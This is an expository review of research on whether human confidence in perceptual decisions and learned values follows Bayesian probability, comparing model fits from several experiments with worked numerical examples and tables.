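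Xue and colleagues doubt that the human pattern follows from the task alone. They trained 30 small artificial neural networks on similar stripes and used the strength of each network's output as its confidence. The networks produced the folded X for contrast as well as angle. This is limited evidence against a Bayesian explanation, because an ideal observer who knows the difficulty grows more confident on errors as the task gets easier. The networks may not have learned to use contrast as such an observer would.

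The result of their other check is harder to reconcile with the ideal observer. They analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people were told how difficult each trial was. The folded X disappeared, but confidence on errors did not clearly start to rise, whereas it does for the ideal observer in the table. Xue (2024) had based a new signature on information about difficulty and found results contrary to the Bayesian hypothesis in three experiments.

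### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Another approach is to look for two conditions in which people are equally accurate but not equally confident. Rahnev calls this a *confidence-accuracy dissociation*, a term he also uses when people are more confident in the condition where they are less accurate. He finds well over 50 perception studies that report one, most of them from the past 15 years.

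In one type of experiment, the experimenter strengthens the evidence for both answers. People see two overlapping sets of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, and say which has the higher contrast. They are more confident when both contrasts are high than when both are low, even though the researchers have adjusted the contrasts to keep accuracy the same. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex made people worse at a visual task but more confident.

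Xue and colleagues found in their own data that people judged faint stripes at a large angle more accurately than clear stripes at a small angle, but were less confident about the faint ones. An ideal observer could partly produce this pattern. If it could see the contrast but not the angle, it would be overconfident about clear stripes at a small angle and underconfident about faint stripes at a large one. That would narrow the gap in confidence, but not necessarily reverse it.

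Rahnev considers *variance neglect* the most promising explanation for most of these dissociations. Suppose the evidence averages +0.5 or −0.5 with an SD of 1 in one condition, and +1 or −1 with an SD of 2 in another. In both, d′ is 1 and people are right 69 percent of the time. If they ignore the difference in variance and report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 units from the midpoint, they do so on 18 percent of trials in the first condition and 51 percent in the second. An ideal observer would move the criterion to 3 units in the second condition and report high confidence on 18 percent of trials in both.

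People move their criteria when noise changes, but too little, which is enough to produce a dissociation. Variance neglect does not explain every result, though. In some experiments, people judged the average colour or direction of a group of items and were less confident when the items varied more, even though the researchers had strengthened the average signal to keep accuracy equal.

Variance neglect also doesn't settle whether confidence is Bayesian. A person who underestimates the noise in one condition and then applies Bayes' rule will be overconfident there. Khalvati and colleagues built a Bayesian model with such incomplete knowledge, and it reproduced several known discrepancies between confidence and accuracy. According to Rahnev, the model explains the effect of stronger evidence for both answers through variance neglect, so he considers the neglect a more direct explanation. As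 with a mistaken prior, the Bayesian account is supported only if the same mistaken belief about noise also explains something else, such as how people combine that evidence with a prior.

### Extra weight for the chosen option

The other well-known explanation is the *positive evidence bias*, the tendency for confidence to depend more on evidence for the chosen option than on evidence against it. Suppose the brain has a separate signal for each option, e₁ and e₂. The signal for the true option averages 1, the other averages 0, and both have an SD of 1. The log odds in favour of the first option are then e₁ − e₂. If the signals for the chosen and rejected options rise by the same amount, an ideal observer's confidence should therefore stay the same.

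*Evidence weightings in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, by Mazor, Charles and colleagues, reports three experiments that tested this with 10, 102 and 100 people. In the first, people judged which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. The proportion of dots moving together changed at random throughout each trial, so the researchers could check which fluctuations went with high confidence. Motion in the chosen direction raised confidence more than motion in the other direction lowered it, and this bias appeared in all three experiments.

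Rahnev accepts that such results are reliable but questions what they reveal. The researchers measure fluctuations in the stimulus, but confidence depends on the internal evidence, and nobody knows exactly how the stimulus produces that evidence. If the internal response to motion grows unevenly, equal weights on the internal evidence could look unequal when researchers estimate them from the stimulus.

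Peters and colleagues tried to measure the internal evidence more directly. Six people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, judged whether degraded images showed faces or houses and were right 81 percent of the time. The researchers trained a program to identify the kind of image from the electrical activity, and used it to estimate the neural evidence for "face" and for "house" on each trial.

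The difference between the two signals predicted people's choices significantly better than either signal alone. It predicted their confidence no better than the signal for the chosen option did (p = 0.53). Peters and colleagues conclude that the evidence against a choice was available in the brain but that people largely ignored it when judging their confidence. The study tested six people, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. In a direct comparison, the rule that used only the signal for the chosen option predicted confidence better in 72.8 percent of cases. Chance would be 50 percent, so this result favours that rule only moderately.

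An observer who completely ignored the rejected option could also be more confident in a harder choice than in an easier one. Rahnev imagines someone judging which of two circles contains more dots, with 100 and 80 dots in one condition and 100 and 99 in the other. He simulated an observer with noise of 15 dots who feels highly confident whenever the chosen circle seems to contain more than 110. This observer is right on 83 percent of trials in the first condition and 52 percent in the second, but is highly confident on 27 percent in the first and 43 percent in the second. People are more confident in the easier condition, so an extreme version of the bias seems wrong, although they might still give the rejected option too little weight.

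### Assumptions that would make the bias optimal

Some researchers argue that the bias is a sensible response to the world outside the laboratory. An object on a table could be an apple, a book or countless other things, and nobody could track the evidence against all of them. Mazor and colleagues describe a proposal that people therefore judge confidence much as they judge whether anything is there. Outside the laboratory, an object that is easy to see is usually easy to identify too. In Mazor and colleagues' own experiments, people also gave extra weight to positive evidence when deciding whether coherent motion was present, which fits this proposal.

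A second argument, by Kiyofumi Miyoshi and Hakwan Lau, concerns the noise. The signal for an option that is really present may vary more than the signal for one that is absent. If its SD is 2 instead of 1, the log odds are no longer e₁ − e₂ but f(e₁) − f(e₂), where

f(e) = e²/2 − (e − 1)²/8.

The slope of f is 0.75e + 0.25, so a small change in a signal affects the ideal observer's confidence more when the signal is stronger. If the chosen signal is 2 and the rejected one is 0, the slopes are 1.75 and 0.25, and a small change in the chosen signal has seven times the effect of the same change in the rejected one. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues used deep neural networks that judged naturalistic images, and attributed several dissociations between choices and confidence to adaptation to the statistics of sensory input.

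These arguments show that a positive evidence bias doesn't by itself refute Bayesian confidence. They do rest on a likelihood chosen after the fact, but that choice makes predictions of its own. Suppose the signal for the chosen option is 2, and the signal for the rejected option varies:

| Signal for the rejected option | Ideal confidence, equal SDs | Ideal confidence, unequal SDs | Confidence from the chosen signal only |
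|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | No change |
| 1 | 73% | 80% | No change |
| 1.5 | 62% | 69% | No change |

When the two signals have unequal standard deviations, the ideal observer's confidence falls slowly at first as the rejected signal grows, then faster. An observer who ignores the rejected option loses no confidence. If an observer always gives the rejected signal a fixed but smaller weight, their confidence, measured in log odds, falls at a steady rate. To tell these observers apart, an experimenter would need to use people's choices alone to estimate how variable the two signals are, then predict the confidence ratings without adjusting that estimate.

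## Comparing Bayesian and rival models of confidence

Simple patterns in confidence ratings can't show whether people compute the probability of being correct, so researchers now fit complete models to every choice and rating. This helps only if the models make different predictions for the task, which they don't when the task has a single level of difficulty. Much of the work since 2015 has gone into finding tasks where the predictions differ.

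### Two signals on each trial

One solution is to give people two signals instead of one. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed people two brief displays, one after the other, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest. They said which display it was in and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

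In all three of the models, each display produces one noisy signal and the observer picks the display with the stronger one. Confidence then depends on the difference between the signals, on the chosen signal alone, or on the Bayesian probability of being correct. The probability is not simply a function of the difference, because the observer doesn't know which of four amounts of contrast (0.015, 0.035, 0.07 or 0.15) the experimenter has added. If each signal has a noise SD of 0.05, Bayes' rule gives these values:

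| Weaker signal | Stronger signal | Difference | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 88% |

An observer who bases confidence on the difference is equally confident in the top two rows, and one who uses only the chosen signal is equally confident in the bottom two. Only the Bayesian observer has a different level of confidence in each row.

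Eleven people chose a display and then rated their confidence. Another 15 gave both answers at once by moving a marker along a line. If everyone in a group used the same model, the data favoured the Bayesian one by a factor of about 10²⁵ for separate answers and about 10⁴ for combined ones. In individual fits, the Bayesian model did reliably better than the chosen-signal model across people for separate answers (p < 0.006) but not for combined ones (p ≈ 0.35), where about half the people seemed to use each model. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that having to do two things at once led some people to take a shortcut.

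This is some of the clearest evidence for Bayesian confidence, but the study has some weaknesses. People received feedback after each of the 480 trials, so they could have learned which ratings suited which signals. The two groups were made up of different people, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. The three models also predicted very similar ratings for the contrasts in the experiment, so the comparison between them depends on small differences.

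### Varying how clearly people see

In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, William Adler and Wei Ji Ma made the models' predictions differ more by varying both the tilt of a shape and how clearly people could see that tilt. Eleven people sorted tilted shapes, flashed for a twentieth of a second, into two categories. In one task, the categories had average tilts of −4° and +4° and the same SD of 5°. In the other, both categories averaged 0° (horizontal), but one had an SD of 3° and the other 12°, so a nearly horizontal shape probably belonged to the narrow category and a steep one to the wide category. The tilt was shown at six levels of clarity, in random order. Each person completed 4,320 test trials without feedback, reporting both the category and their confidence, from 1 to 4, with a single button press.

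When the categories differ only in their spread, the ideal observer must know how large the noise is to choose a category, as well as to judge its confidence. The ideal boundary lies 5.9° from horizontal if the noise has an SD of 2°, 8.3° if the SD is 5° and 12.6° if it is 10°. Noise also limits confidence, so with an SD of 10° the ideal observer is never more than 60 percent sure that a shape belongs to the narrow category, however close to horizontal it looks.

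Adler and Ma's simplest rival model keeps every boundary fixed regardless of the noise. It performed much worse than the Bayesian model, by 2,265 cross-validated log-likelihood units summed over the 11 people. (The gap would be about twice as large on the AIC scale.) People evidently adjust to how clearly they see on each trial.

The other main rivals also adjust for noise, but without calculating a probability. Their boundaries move outward as a linear or quadratic function of the noise. These rules can come very close to the Bayesian one. For example, a straight line through the ideal category boundaries at 2° and 10° of noise gives 8.4° at 5°, which is almost exactly right. Yet the linear and quadratic models fit better than the Bayesian model by 1,398 and 1,167 units, even after Adler and Ma had improved the Bayesian model by adding noise to its posterior. Over some 47,500 trials, a lead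 of 1,398 means that the linear rule made the average response only about 3 percent more probable. The evidence for the linear rule is strong because there were so many trials. The Bayesian model was still a useful description, although it was visibly wrong when the shapes were easiest to see.

People may have calculated correctly from wrong beliefs. Adler and Ma tested this with models in which the noise could take any value at each reliability level. The quadratic rule then led the Bayesian model by 1,676. The lead fell to 768 when they let the Bayesian observer be wrong about the spread of the categories. It fell to 362, less than a quarter of its original size, when they let the observer be wrong about its own noise instead.

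The linear rule still outperformed the Bayesian model, by 595, when Adler and Ma fitted only the category choices. The Bayesian model's failure in this experiment is therefore at least partly a failure to explain how people sort the shapes. In a further experiment that used only the categories with different spreads, the Bayesian model and the quadratic rule fitted the choices about equally well, but the quadratic rule outperformed the Bayesian model by 1,361 on choices and confidence together.

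Adler and Ma also checked whether Aitchison and colleagues had found Bayesian confidence because they collected confidence reports separately and gave feedback. With both features added, the linear rule still won, by 396. Another result counts against the idea that confidence depends only on evidence for the chosen option. Very steep tilts are rare even in the wide category, so an observer who ignored the narrow category should have become less confident about steeply tilted shapes, but people became more confident.

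West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, gave eight people the same two kinds of task with tilted patterns and with tones of different pitch. For both sight and hearing, rules that scale the evidence by the uncertainty fitted best, and the Bayesian models did worst where the categories differed in spread. The best model used the same type of rule for both senses but with different settings for each. The sample was small, but the result makes it less likely that Adler and Ma's finding is specific to judging tilt.

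The only justification for the linear and quadratic rules is that they fit the data. Adler and Ma lean toward treating them as benchmarks for a better-justified model, which might take into account how much energy neurons use or what operations they can perform.

### Three possible answers

With three possible answers, unlike with two, the probability of the chosen answer doesn't determine the probabilities of the others. Suppose an observer gives the answers probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 percent on one trial and 50, 25 and 25 percent on another. The chosen answer is equally probable both times, so the Bayesian confidence hypothesis predicts equal confidence. But the runner-up is much closer on the first trial, and the observer might well feel less sure.

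*Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, by Hsin-Hung Li and Wei Ji Ma, compared three models of confidence. People saw three overlapping clouds of coloured dots and one black dot, judged which cloud the black dot belonged to, and reported their confidence. In the Bayesian model, confidence depends on the probability that the chosen cloud is correct. In the other two, it depends on how far that probability exceeds the runner-up's, or on the overall uncertainty across all three clouds. The model based on the gap between the chosen cloud and the runner-up fit best in all three experiments, which had 13, 11 and 11 participants. Its total AIC (lower is better) was 391, 541 and 100 points below the Bayesian model's, and more than 1,000 points below the overall-uncertainty model's each time.

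The first two experiments had no strictly correct answer, because the researchers did not draw the black dot from any of the clouds. People who never learn whether they are right may have little reason to report a probability of being right. In the third experiment, the researchers drew the dot from one of the clouds and gave people feedback. The lead was much smaller in that experiment, at 100 points, but simulations showed that the different dot positions were enough to explain the drop.

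This defeat differs from the one in Adler and Ma's experiment. All of Li and Ma's main models apply Bayes' rule to get a probability for each cloud, and the simpler rules they tried did no better than the winner. Their stimuli also stayed on the screen at full contrast for as long as people liked, so there was hardly any sensory noise to misjudge. People's confidence deviated only in which quantity they took from the posterior. Li and Ma suggest that the lead might matter because an observer who knows that their own calculation is noisy could consider how likely they are to have picked the best option, and a close runner-up makes that less likely.

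### Easy decisions and repeated trials

Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, used easy judgements because probabilities have an upper limit, unlike distances. Sixteen people saw two or five dots and judged whether the invisible centre of the distribution that produced them was left or right of the middle of the screen. The distribution had one of three spreads. After every two decisions, people chose the one they were more confident about, so they didn't need a rating scale. Their left-right judgements were correct 91 percent of the time overall, 95 percent for the decisions they were more confident about and 85 percent for the others.

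A heuristic that added up the position, number and tightness of the dots as separate cues was the best of 12 models on average. It fitted seven people best. Distance from the middle divided by its uncertainty fitted another seven best, and a model based on the probability of being correct fitted only two best. The heuristic led the closest-scoring distance model by an average of 10.8 points, with a standard error of 26.9, so the data don't show which of the two fits the group better.

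The seven people who went by scaled distance may also be closer to the Bayesian ideal than that label suggests. If all positions are equally likely beforehand and the noise is Gaussian, the probability of being correct depends only on the scaled distance, rising from 97.7 percent at 2 SDs to 99.9 percent at 3. Without further noise, a person would prefer the same decision whether they compared distances or probabilities. The two models differ only when the comparison itself is noisy, because a small error can reverse a difference of 2 percentage points but seldom a difference of a whole SD. The fits are therefore evidence against these people comparing confidence on a probability scale, but the fits don't show whether they rank their decisions as a Bayesian observer would.

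Because of a programming mistake, many sessions repeated exactly the same stimuli, up to five times, so Locke and colleagues could check how often people gave the same answer to the same pair. For 14 of 15 people, the answers agreed more often than that person's best-fitting model predicted. Even the best-fitting models are therefore incomplete, because they treat as random something that people did consistently.

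### Telling people how hard the trial is

Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, returned to the simplest task, a choice between two tilts. They noticed that even this task can separate the models if people know how difficult each trial is. Suppose a person moves from low to high confidence when the log odds of being correct (d′ times the distance from the midpoint) reach 1. That happens at a different distance for each level of difficulty. A person who goes by the strength of the evidence keeps the criterion at the same distance, and so accepts a different probability each time:

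| d′ | Bayesian criterion | Evidence-strength criterion | Probability of being correct at the evidence-strength criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 SDs | 1 SD | 62% |
| 1 | 1 SD | 1 SD | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 SDs | 1 SD | 88% |

To measure how far a criterion moved, Xue and colleagues divided the difference between its hard and easy values by their sum, ignoring the sign. For the values in the table, a Bayesian observer would score 0.6 for the criterion's position in SDs and 0 for its log odds, while an evidence-strength observer would score 0 for position and 0.6 for log odds.

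They applied this to three experiments with 20 people each and three levels of contrast. The first was an existing data set with 2,800 trials per person. The contrast varied at random, and people could judge the difficulty only from how the pattern looked. In the second, with 750 trials, a cue announced the difficulty before every trial, and people had practised with feedback. In the third, with 720 trials, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time, and people received feedback throughout.

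| Information about difficulty | Change in position | Change in log odds | Average AIC lead of evidence-strength models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look of the pattern | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2,122 |
| A cue before each trial | 0.17 | 0.46 | 591 |
| Runs of equal difficulty | 0.19 | 0.51 | 361 |

In every experiment, all ten criteria were much more stable in position than in log odds. The researchers also fitted eight versions of each type of model, with and without lapses of attention, noise in the confidence judgement, and matching criteria for the two answers. The evidence-strength version did better in all 24 comparisons. The models in each pair had the same number of parameters, so extra flexibility can't explain this. In the first experiment, the best evidence-strength model also outperformed the best Bayesian one for each of the 20 people.

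The rival models' leads over the Bayesian model in the table are summed over trials, and the first experiment had nearly four times as many trials as the others. Per trial, the lead was about as large with cues announcing the difficulty as without them, and about a third smaller when the difficulty stayed constant over long runs with feedback.

People didn't behave as pure evidence-strength observers either. Their criteria moved by 0.17 in the experiment with cues and 0.19 in the one with runs, while the best evidence-strength model moved them by only 0.06 and 0.10. The Bayesian model came closer, with 0.14 and 0.18, but it failed to match people's log odds because it kept them almost constant.

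Practice also brought people nearer to the Bayesian pattern. When Xue and colleagues split each run of 120 trials in two, the evidence-strength models' lead fell from 179 points in the first half to 90 in the second. Across the third experiment, the change in position rose from 0.24 in the early runs to 0.47 in the late ones, while the change in log odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52, leaving the two nearly equal. The experiment ended there, so nobody knows whether longer training would have completed the shift. If it had, people might have learned where to put each criterion by trial and error, since they had feedback on every trial.

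Much of the apparent conflict between this result and Adler and Ma's finding that fixed boundaries fit very badly comes from a difference in units. Xue and colleagues measured criteria in SDs of the noise, while Adler and Ma measured them in degrees of tilt. If stimuli are tilted 1° to either side, noise of 1°, 2° and 4° gives a d′ of 2, 1 and 0.5. A criterion that stays at 1 SD then lies at 1°, 2° and 4°, so it widens in proportion to the noise, as a linear rule does. A criterion that hardly moves in SDs can therefore still move outward in degrees, as the boundaries do in Adler and Ma's best-fitting models. Whether a person with a constant criterion in SDs uses uncertainty at all depends on whether lower contrast makes the brain's signal noisier or only weaker, and researchers can't determine that from choices and ratings alone.

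The Bayesian confidence hypothesis, as Xue and colleagues define it, combines three assumptions: people know the structure of the task, they estimate the probability of being correct, and they do so without error. The data show that at least one is false. Xue and colleagues think it very unlikely that people didn't know the difficulty, given the cues, feedback and long training. To explain the data, errors in the calculation would have to be just the right size to leave the criteria nearly unchanged. They therefore suspect that people don't estimate the probability at all, since the evidence-strength model fits without any added mechanism, but they say their results can't establish this.

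The shift with practice weakens that suspicion, because people who were slowly learning how much their accuracy differed between levels would show the same shift. A person can also know that a trial is "easy" without knowing that its d′ is 2, and someone who believes that d′ ranges only from 0.9 to 1.2 will hardly move the criterion.

### Many answers and raw evidence

*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* tested whether people compare the top two options by probability or by the evidence itself, which Li and Ma's experiment didn't test. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8. Medha Shekhar and her colleagues estimated how much evidence each image provides for each digit using an artificial neural network that they had built earlier to imitate human choices and response times. They then converted that evidence into confidence in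 seven ways and fitted each to people's ratings.

The model that based confidence on the difference in raw evidence between the top two digits fitted best. It beat the model based on the difference in probability between the top two by an average of 15.7 AIC points per person, the one based on the chosen digit's evidence alone by 58.7, and the one based on the Bayesian probability of being correct, which fitted worst, by 80.6.

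The runner-up, 11.6 points behind, was the probability of the top digit minus the average probability of the other seven. If the top digit has probability p, that equals (8p − 1)/7, which rises and falls with p. With freely placed criteria, this model should fit as well as the Bayesian one whenever the chosen digit is also the most probable, yet it fit better by 69 points. The gap must come from another difference between the models, such as how they handled trials on which the network chose a digit that did not have the highest posterior. The Bayesian model's last place is therefore weak evidence against the idea that confidence reflects the probability of being correct. The network is also an imperfect stand-in for people, because under all seven rules it became more confident when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed, while people's confidence hardly changed.

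A simpler task gives firmer support for the idea that confidence is based on raw evidence. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2026), in *Probability versus Evidence*, asked people which of three to five coloured clouds had the most dots. They estimated the internal evidence from people's choices, which a two-parameter model explained very well, and then compared six models of confidence. The model based on the difference in evidence between the top two clouds performed best in all three experiments, by at least 61, 303 and 2,110 points respectively.

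The probability models also missed one pattern entirely. When the researchers increased the number of dots but kept the ratios between the clouds the same, accuracy did not change, but people became more confident. Telling 80 dots from 60 is about as hard as telling 40 from 30, even though the difference in evidence is twice as large, because the noise in judging a number grows with the number. A Bayesian observer who knows how the noise grows should be equally confident in both cases. One who underestimates that growth would be more confident with more dots, as people were. Khalvati and colleagues explained other mismatches between confidence and accuracy by this sort of incomplete knowledge. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence against a Bayesian observer who knows the noise accurately than against Bayesian calculation itself.

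### Expectations and confidence

Most of these experiments made all the answers equally likely, so they did not test whether confidence takes the prior into account, as it must if confidence is a posterior probability. Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, tested this with patterns tilted clockwise or counterclockwise of 45°. In some blocks of 120 trials, every tilt within a range was equally likely. In others, only two tilts occurred, one on each side of 45°. A cue told people which type of block it was.

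The prior is symmetrical in both cases, so it shouldn't affect the choice, but it should affect confidence a great deal. With noise of 1° and a measurement 1° clockwise of the boundary, the probability that the pattern is clockwise is 84 percent if all tilts are equally likely, 98 percent if the only possible tilts are 2° to either side, and 73 percent if they are 0.5° to either side. People's choices resembled those of the Bayesian observer, but their confidence did not seem to depend on the type of block.

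The match between people's choices and the Bayesian model is weak evidence that they use Bayes' rule, because comparing the measurement with 45° would produce the same choices. The result for confidence is more informative. The researchers conclude that people's confidence reflects how noisy their perception is but not regularities in the environment, even though they knew the task well.

People do seem to use lifelong expectations when judging their confidence, and to rely on them too much. Constant, Filevich and Mamassian (2025), in *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, studied the expectation that things move slowly, which makes parallel lines sliding behind a round window seem to move at right angles to their orientation. Twenty-four people judged whether lines moved toward an orange or a blue arc at the edge of the window. In one condition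 the expected direction favoured one of the colours, and in the other it favoured neither. After each pair of judgements, people said which one they were more confident about. The critical pairs contained one judgement from each condition.

After the researchers allowed for differences in how consistently people chose, people still preferred the judgement that the expectation had influenced in about 62 percent of choices. A Bayesian model fitted to the colour choices predicted a preference for the other judgement, because in that condition the two expected directions lie far to either side of the boundary between the colours. They pull the posterior away from the boundary, which should raise confidence.

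The best of six models combined the posterior with an extra cue, the amount of motion in the expected direction. Its AIC was 4,913 points better than the Bayesian model's, but only 89 points better than that of a second Bayesian model, which assumes efficient coding, so that the senses represent expected directions more precisely. Constant and colleagues had fitted the efficient-coding model to the colour choices alone, whereas they had tuned the weight of the extra cue to the confidence data. The efficient-coding model still predicted too small a preference, and it was the better of the two for only seven people, while the extra-cue model was better for 15. Even so, changing the likelihood to reflect efficient coding removed 98 percent of the original Bayesian model's AIC deficit, and the researchers do not regard their findings as strict evidence for or against Bayesian confidence.

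The two studies tested different kinds of prior, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether confidence depends on priors. The lifelong expectation favoured one answer and changed what people saw, whereas the cued distribution favoured neither answer and was relevant only to how sure people should be. Someone could easily absorb the first kind through perception itself, yet never think to apply the second when rating confidence.

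### Decision time and the case for Bayesian confidence

The comparisons so far mostly treat the evidence as if it arrived all at once. When people choose when to respond, they are usually less confident in slower decisions. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues try to explain this in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* with the *drift diffusion model*, a standard account of choices and response times. In that model, the observer adds up the difference in evidence between two options over time and responds when the total reaches a threshold. The total at that moment is the same on every trial, so confidence would never vary if it depended only on that total.

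Time provides the missing information when difficulty varies. A total that takes long to reach the threshold probably comes from weak evidence. Suppose that the noise adds a variance of 1 every second, that the average rate at which evidence arrives varies between trials with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that the threshold is 1.5. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct) = Φ(1.5 / √(t + 1)),

where t is the decision time in seconds and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The probability is 89 percent for a decision after half a second, 81 percent after two seconds and 73 percent after five.

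Calder-Travis and colleagues compared several ways of computing confidence from the same running total of evidence and tested four preregistered predictions. Their results favour confidence that follows the accumulated evidence with a penalty for time, as in the Bayesian calculation. Some of their models gave a very good to excellent account of the ratings in detail. However, the size of the penalty was not quite right for the task. People are less confident after slow decisions even when the strength of the stimulus never changes. An ideal observer who knew this strength, and whose internal signal was equally strong every time, would not use decision time to judge confidence, because every decision would have the same chance of being correct. People may be applying a rule suited to everyday life, where difficulty varies.

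Other support comes from work on natural sounds, which are much less artificial than tilted stripes. Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, trained a neural network to locate natural sounds in simulated rooms. The network produces a probability distribution over directions instead of a single direction. Its training penalized it for putting little probability on the true location, so it could do well only by giving narrow distributions to sounds that are easy to locate and broad ones to sounds that are hard to locate.

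Sixteen listeners then located tones and bursts of noise played from a large array of loudspeakers and bet between 1 and 5 cents on each answer. They bet more on broadband noise, which is easy to locate, than on pure tones. Across sound types and positions, their average bets correlated with the network's confidence at r = 0.94, although nobody had trained the network on human bets. Human confidence also tracked the network's for pitch.

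This is good evidence that people know which sounds they locate poorly, but much weaker evidence that they compute a probability. A listener who had learned that pure tones and sounds from the side are hard to place would also bet like the network, and the correlation doesn't compare the network with such a rule. Govindarajan and colleagues tested whether confidence is accurate across conditions, and confidence based on Adler and Ma's linear rule would also be nearly accurate.

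### What a defeat refutes

A Bayesian model of confidence can fit the data worse than a rival because people don't calculate a probability, because they calculate it from wrong beliefs about the task, or because they turn it into a report in an unexpected way. Experiments differ in which of these explanations they can exclude. Li and Ma's best-fitting model calculates a full posterior, so their result counts against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis but not against the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. Adler and Ma's linear and quadratic rules contain no posterior, so their success counts against both hypotheses.

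Wrong beliefs are the most troublesome explanation because they can account for so many results. Assuming that people misjudge the noise level removed most of the Bayesian model's deficit in Adler and Ma's data, and could also explain people's extra confidence when they see more dots. Xue and colleagues point out that modellers who choose the belief after seeing the data can rescue almost any Bayesian model. But people surely do have some wrong beliefs about unfamiliar tasks, and a test that assumes they have none examines whether people are well informed as much as whether they are Bayesian.

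Reporting confidence is a further step after calculating it. Suppose a person calculates the probability perfectly but takes "high confidence" to mean high for this sort of trial, and so uses the top half of the scale for the surer half of the trials in each run. The criterion separating low from high ratings would then lie 0.7 SDs from the midpoint when d′ is 0.5 and 1.05 SDs from it when d′ is 2. This criterion moves outward as the task gets easier, whereas the Bayesian criterion moves inward. Mixing the two ways of rating could therefore leave the criterion almost still, as in the experiment with runs of equal difficulty.

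Some evidence suggests that the rating scale does not explain these findings. Xue and colleagues replaced the ratings with response times, counting the fastest quarter of decisions as the most confident, and found the same stable criteria. Locke and colleagues used no rating scale, and the purest Bayesian models still fitted poorly.

An experimenter could test whether people have wrong beliefs about a task's difficulty or don't do the Bayesian calculation by making their choices depend on the same beliefs as their confidence. In Xue and colleagues' task, both tilts were equally common, so the best boundary between the answers was the midpoint whatever people believed about the difficulty. If 80 percent of the patterns tilted right, the ideal boundary would lie 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 SDs to the left of the midpoint for a d′ of 0.5, 1 and 2. A person who treated every trial as having a d′ of 1 would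 keep the boundary at 1.4 SDs and would also keep the same confidence criteria at every difficulty. If people moved the boundary correctly but not their confidence criteria, wrong beliefs about the difficulty could not be the reason. If they moved neither, both explanations would remain possible.

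## Testing confidence in what has been learned

In the experiments on perceptual confidence, people judged how confident they were in a single choice about something they had just seen or heard. People can also be more or less sure of what they have learned from many outcomes. A regular customer may be quite certain that a café's coffee is mediocre, while a newcomer only suspects it. *Value confidence* is certainty about an estimated quantity, such as the average reward of an option, whereas decision confidence is certainty that a choice just made is correct.

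### Two kinds of confidence from the same beliefs

A Bayesian learner has a posterior for the average reward of each option. Value confidence corresponds to the precision of that posterior. Some researchers use its logarithm or one over the SD instead, which ranks beliefs in the same order. Decision confidence is the probability that the chosen option really is the better one. If the posteriors for options A and B are Gaussian and independent, with means m and SDs s, then

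P(A is better) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Suppose a player has tried two slot machines a few times. The posterior for machine A has a mean of 55 points and an SD of 6, and the posterior for machine B has a mean of 47 and an SD of 8. The SD of the difference is √(36 + 64) = 10, so the probability that A is better is Φ(0.8), or 79 percent. Four times as many outcomes would halve both SDs, but the means could also move:

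| Stage | Machine A | Machine B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 55 ± 6 | 47 ± 8 | 79% |
| Later, if the means stay the same | 55 ± 3 | 47 ± 4 | 95% |
| Later, if the means move together | 51 ± 3 | 50 ± 4 | 58% |

More experience always makes this player surer of what each machine pays, but can make the player less sure which machine is better. A player who chooses B anyway, perhaps to learn more about it, should have a decision confidence of 21, 5 or 42 percent.

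### Confidence in an estimated probability

Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015), in *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, asked 18 people to learn probabilities that kept changing. Each person saw or heard four sequences of 380 stimuli, each either A or B. One probability governed what followed an A and another governed what followed a B. Both jumped to new values after about 75 stimuli on average. Every 12 to 18 stimuli, the sequence paused and people used one slider to estimate the probability that the next stimulus would be A and another to show how sure they were of that estimate. The researchers had carefully explained the jumps beforehand, which matters because people often fail to discover them on their own.

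The ideal observer in this task weighs all the ways in which jumps might have divided the sequence. Its estimate is the mean of its posterior, and its confidence is the logarithm of the posterior's precision. People's estimates followed those of the ideal observer closely, and the slope relating the two was clearly above zero in 16 of the 18 participants. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1, but a statistical test found good evidence for a slope of 1 in only three people. Meyniel and colleagues suggest that the others sometimes answered at random. Someone who gives the ideal estimate on 80 percent of trials and random answers averaging 0.5 on the rest would have a slope of 0.8. But systematically avoiding extreme probabilities would also produce a slope below 1.

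People's confidence followed the ideal observer less closely, but still reliably (p = 0.001). They also estimated the true probability more accurately when they felt more confident (p = 0.037).

They might have managed this without a posterior, by using some simple sign of how good an estimate is. For a learner who begins with every probability equally likely, the posterior looks like this after different runs without a jump:

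| Stimuli observed | Estimated probability of A | Posterior SD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 A's out of 10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 9 A's out of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 20 A's out of 40 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

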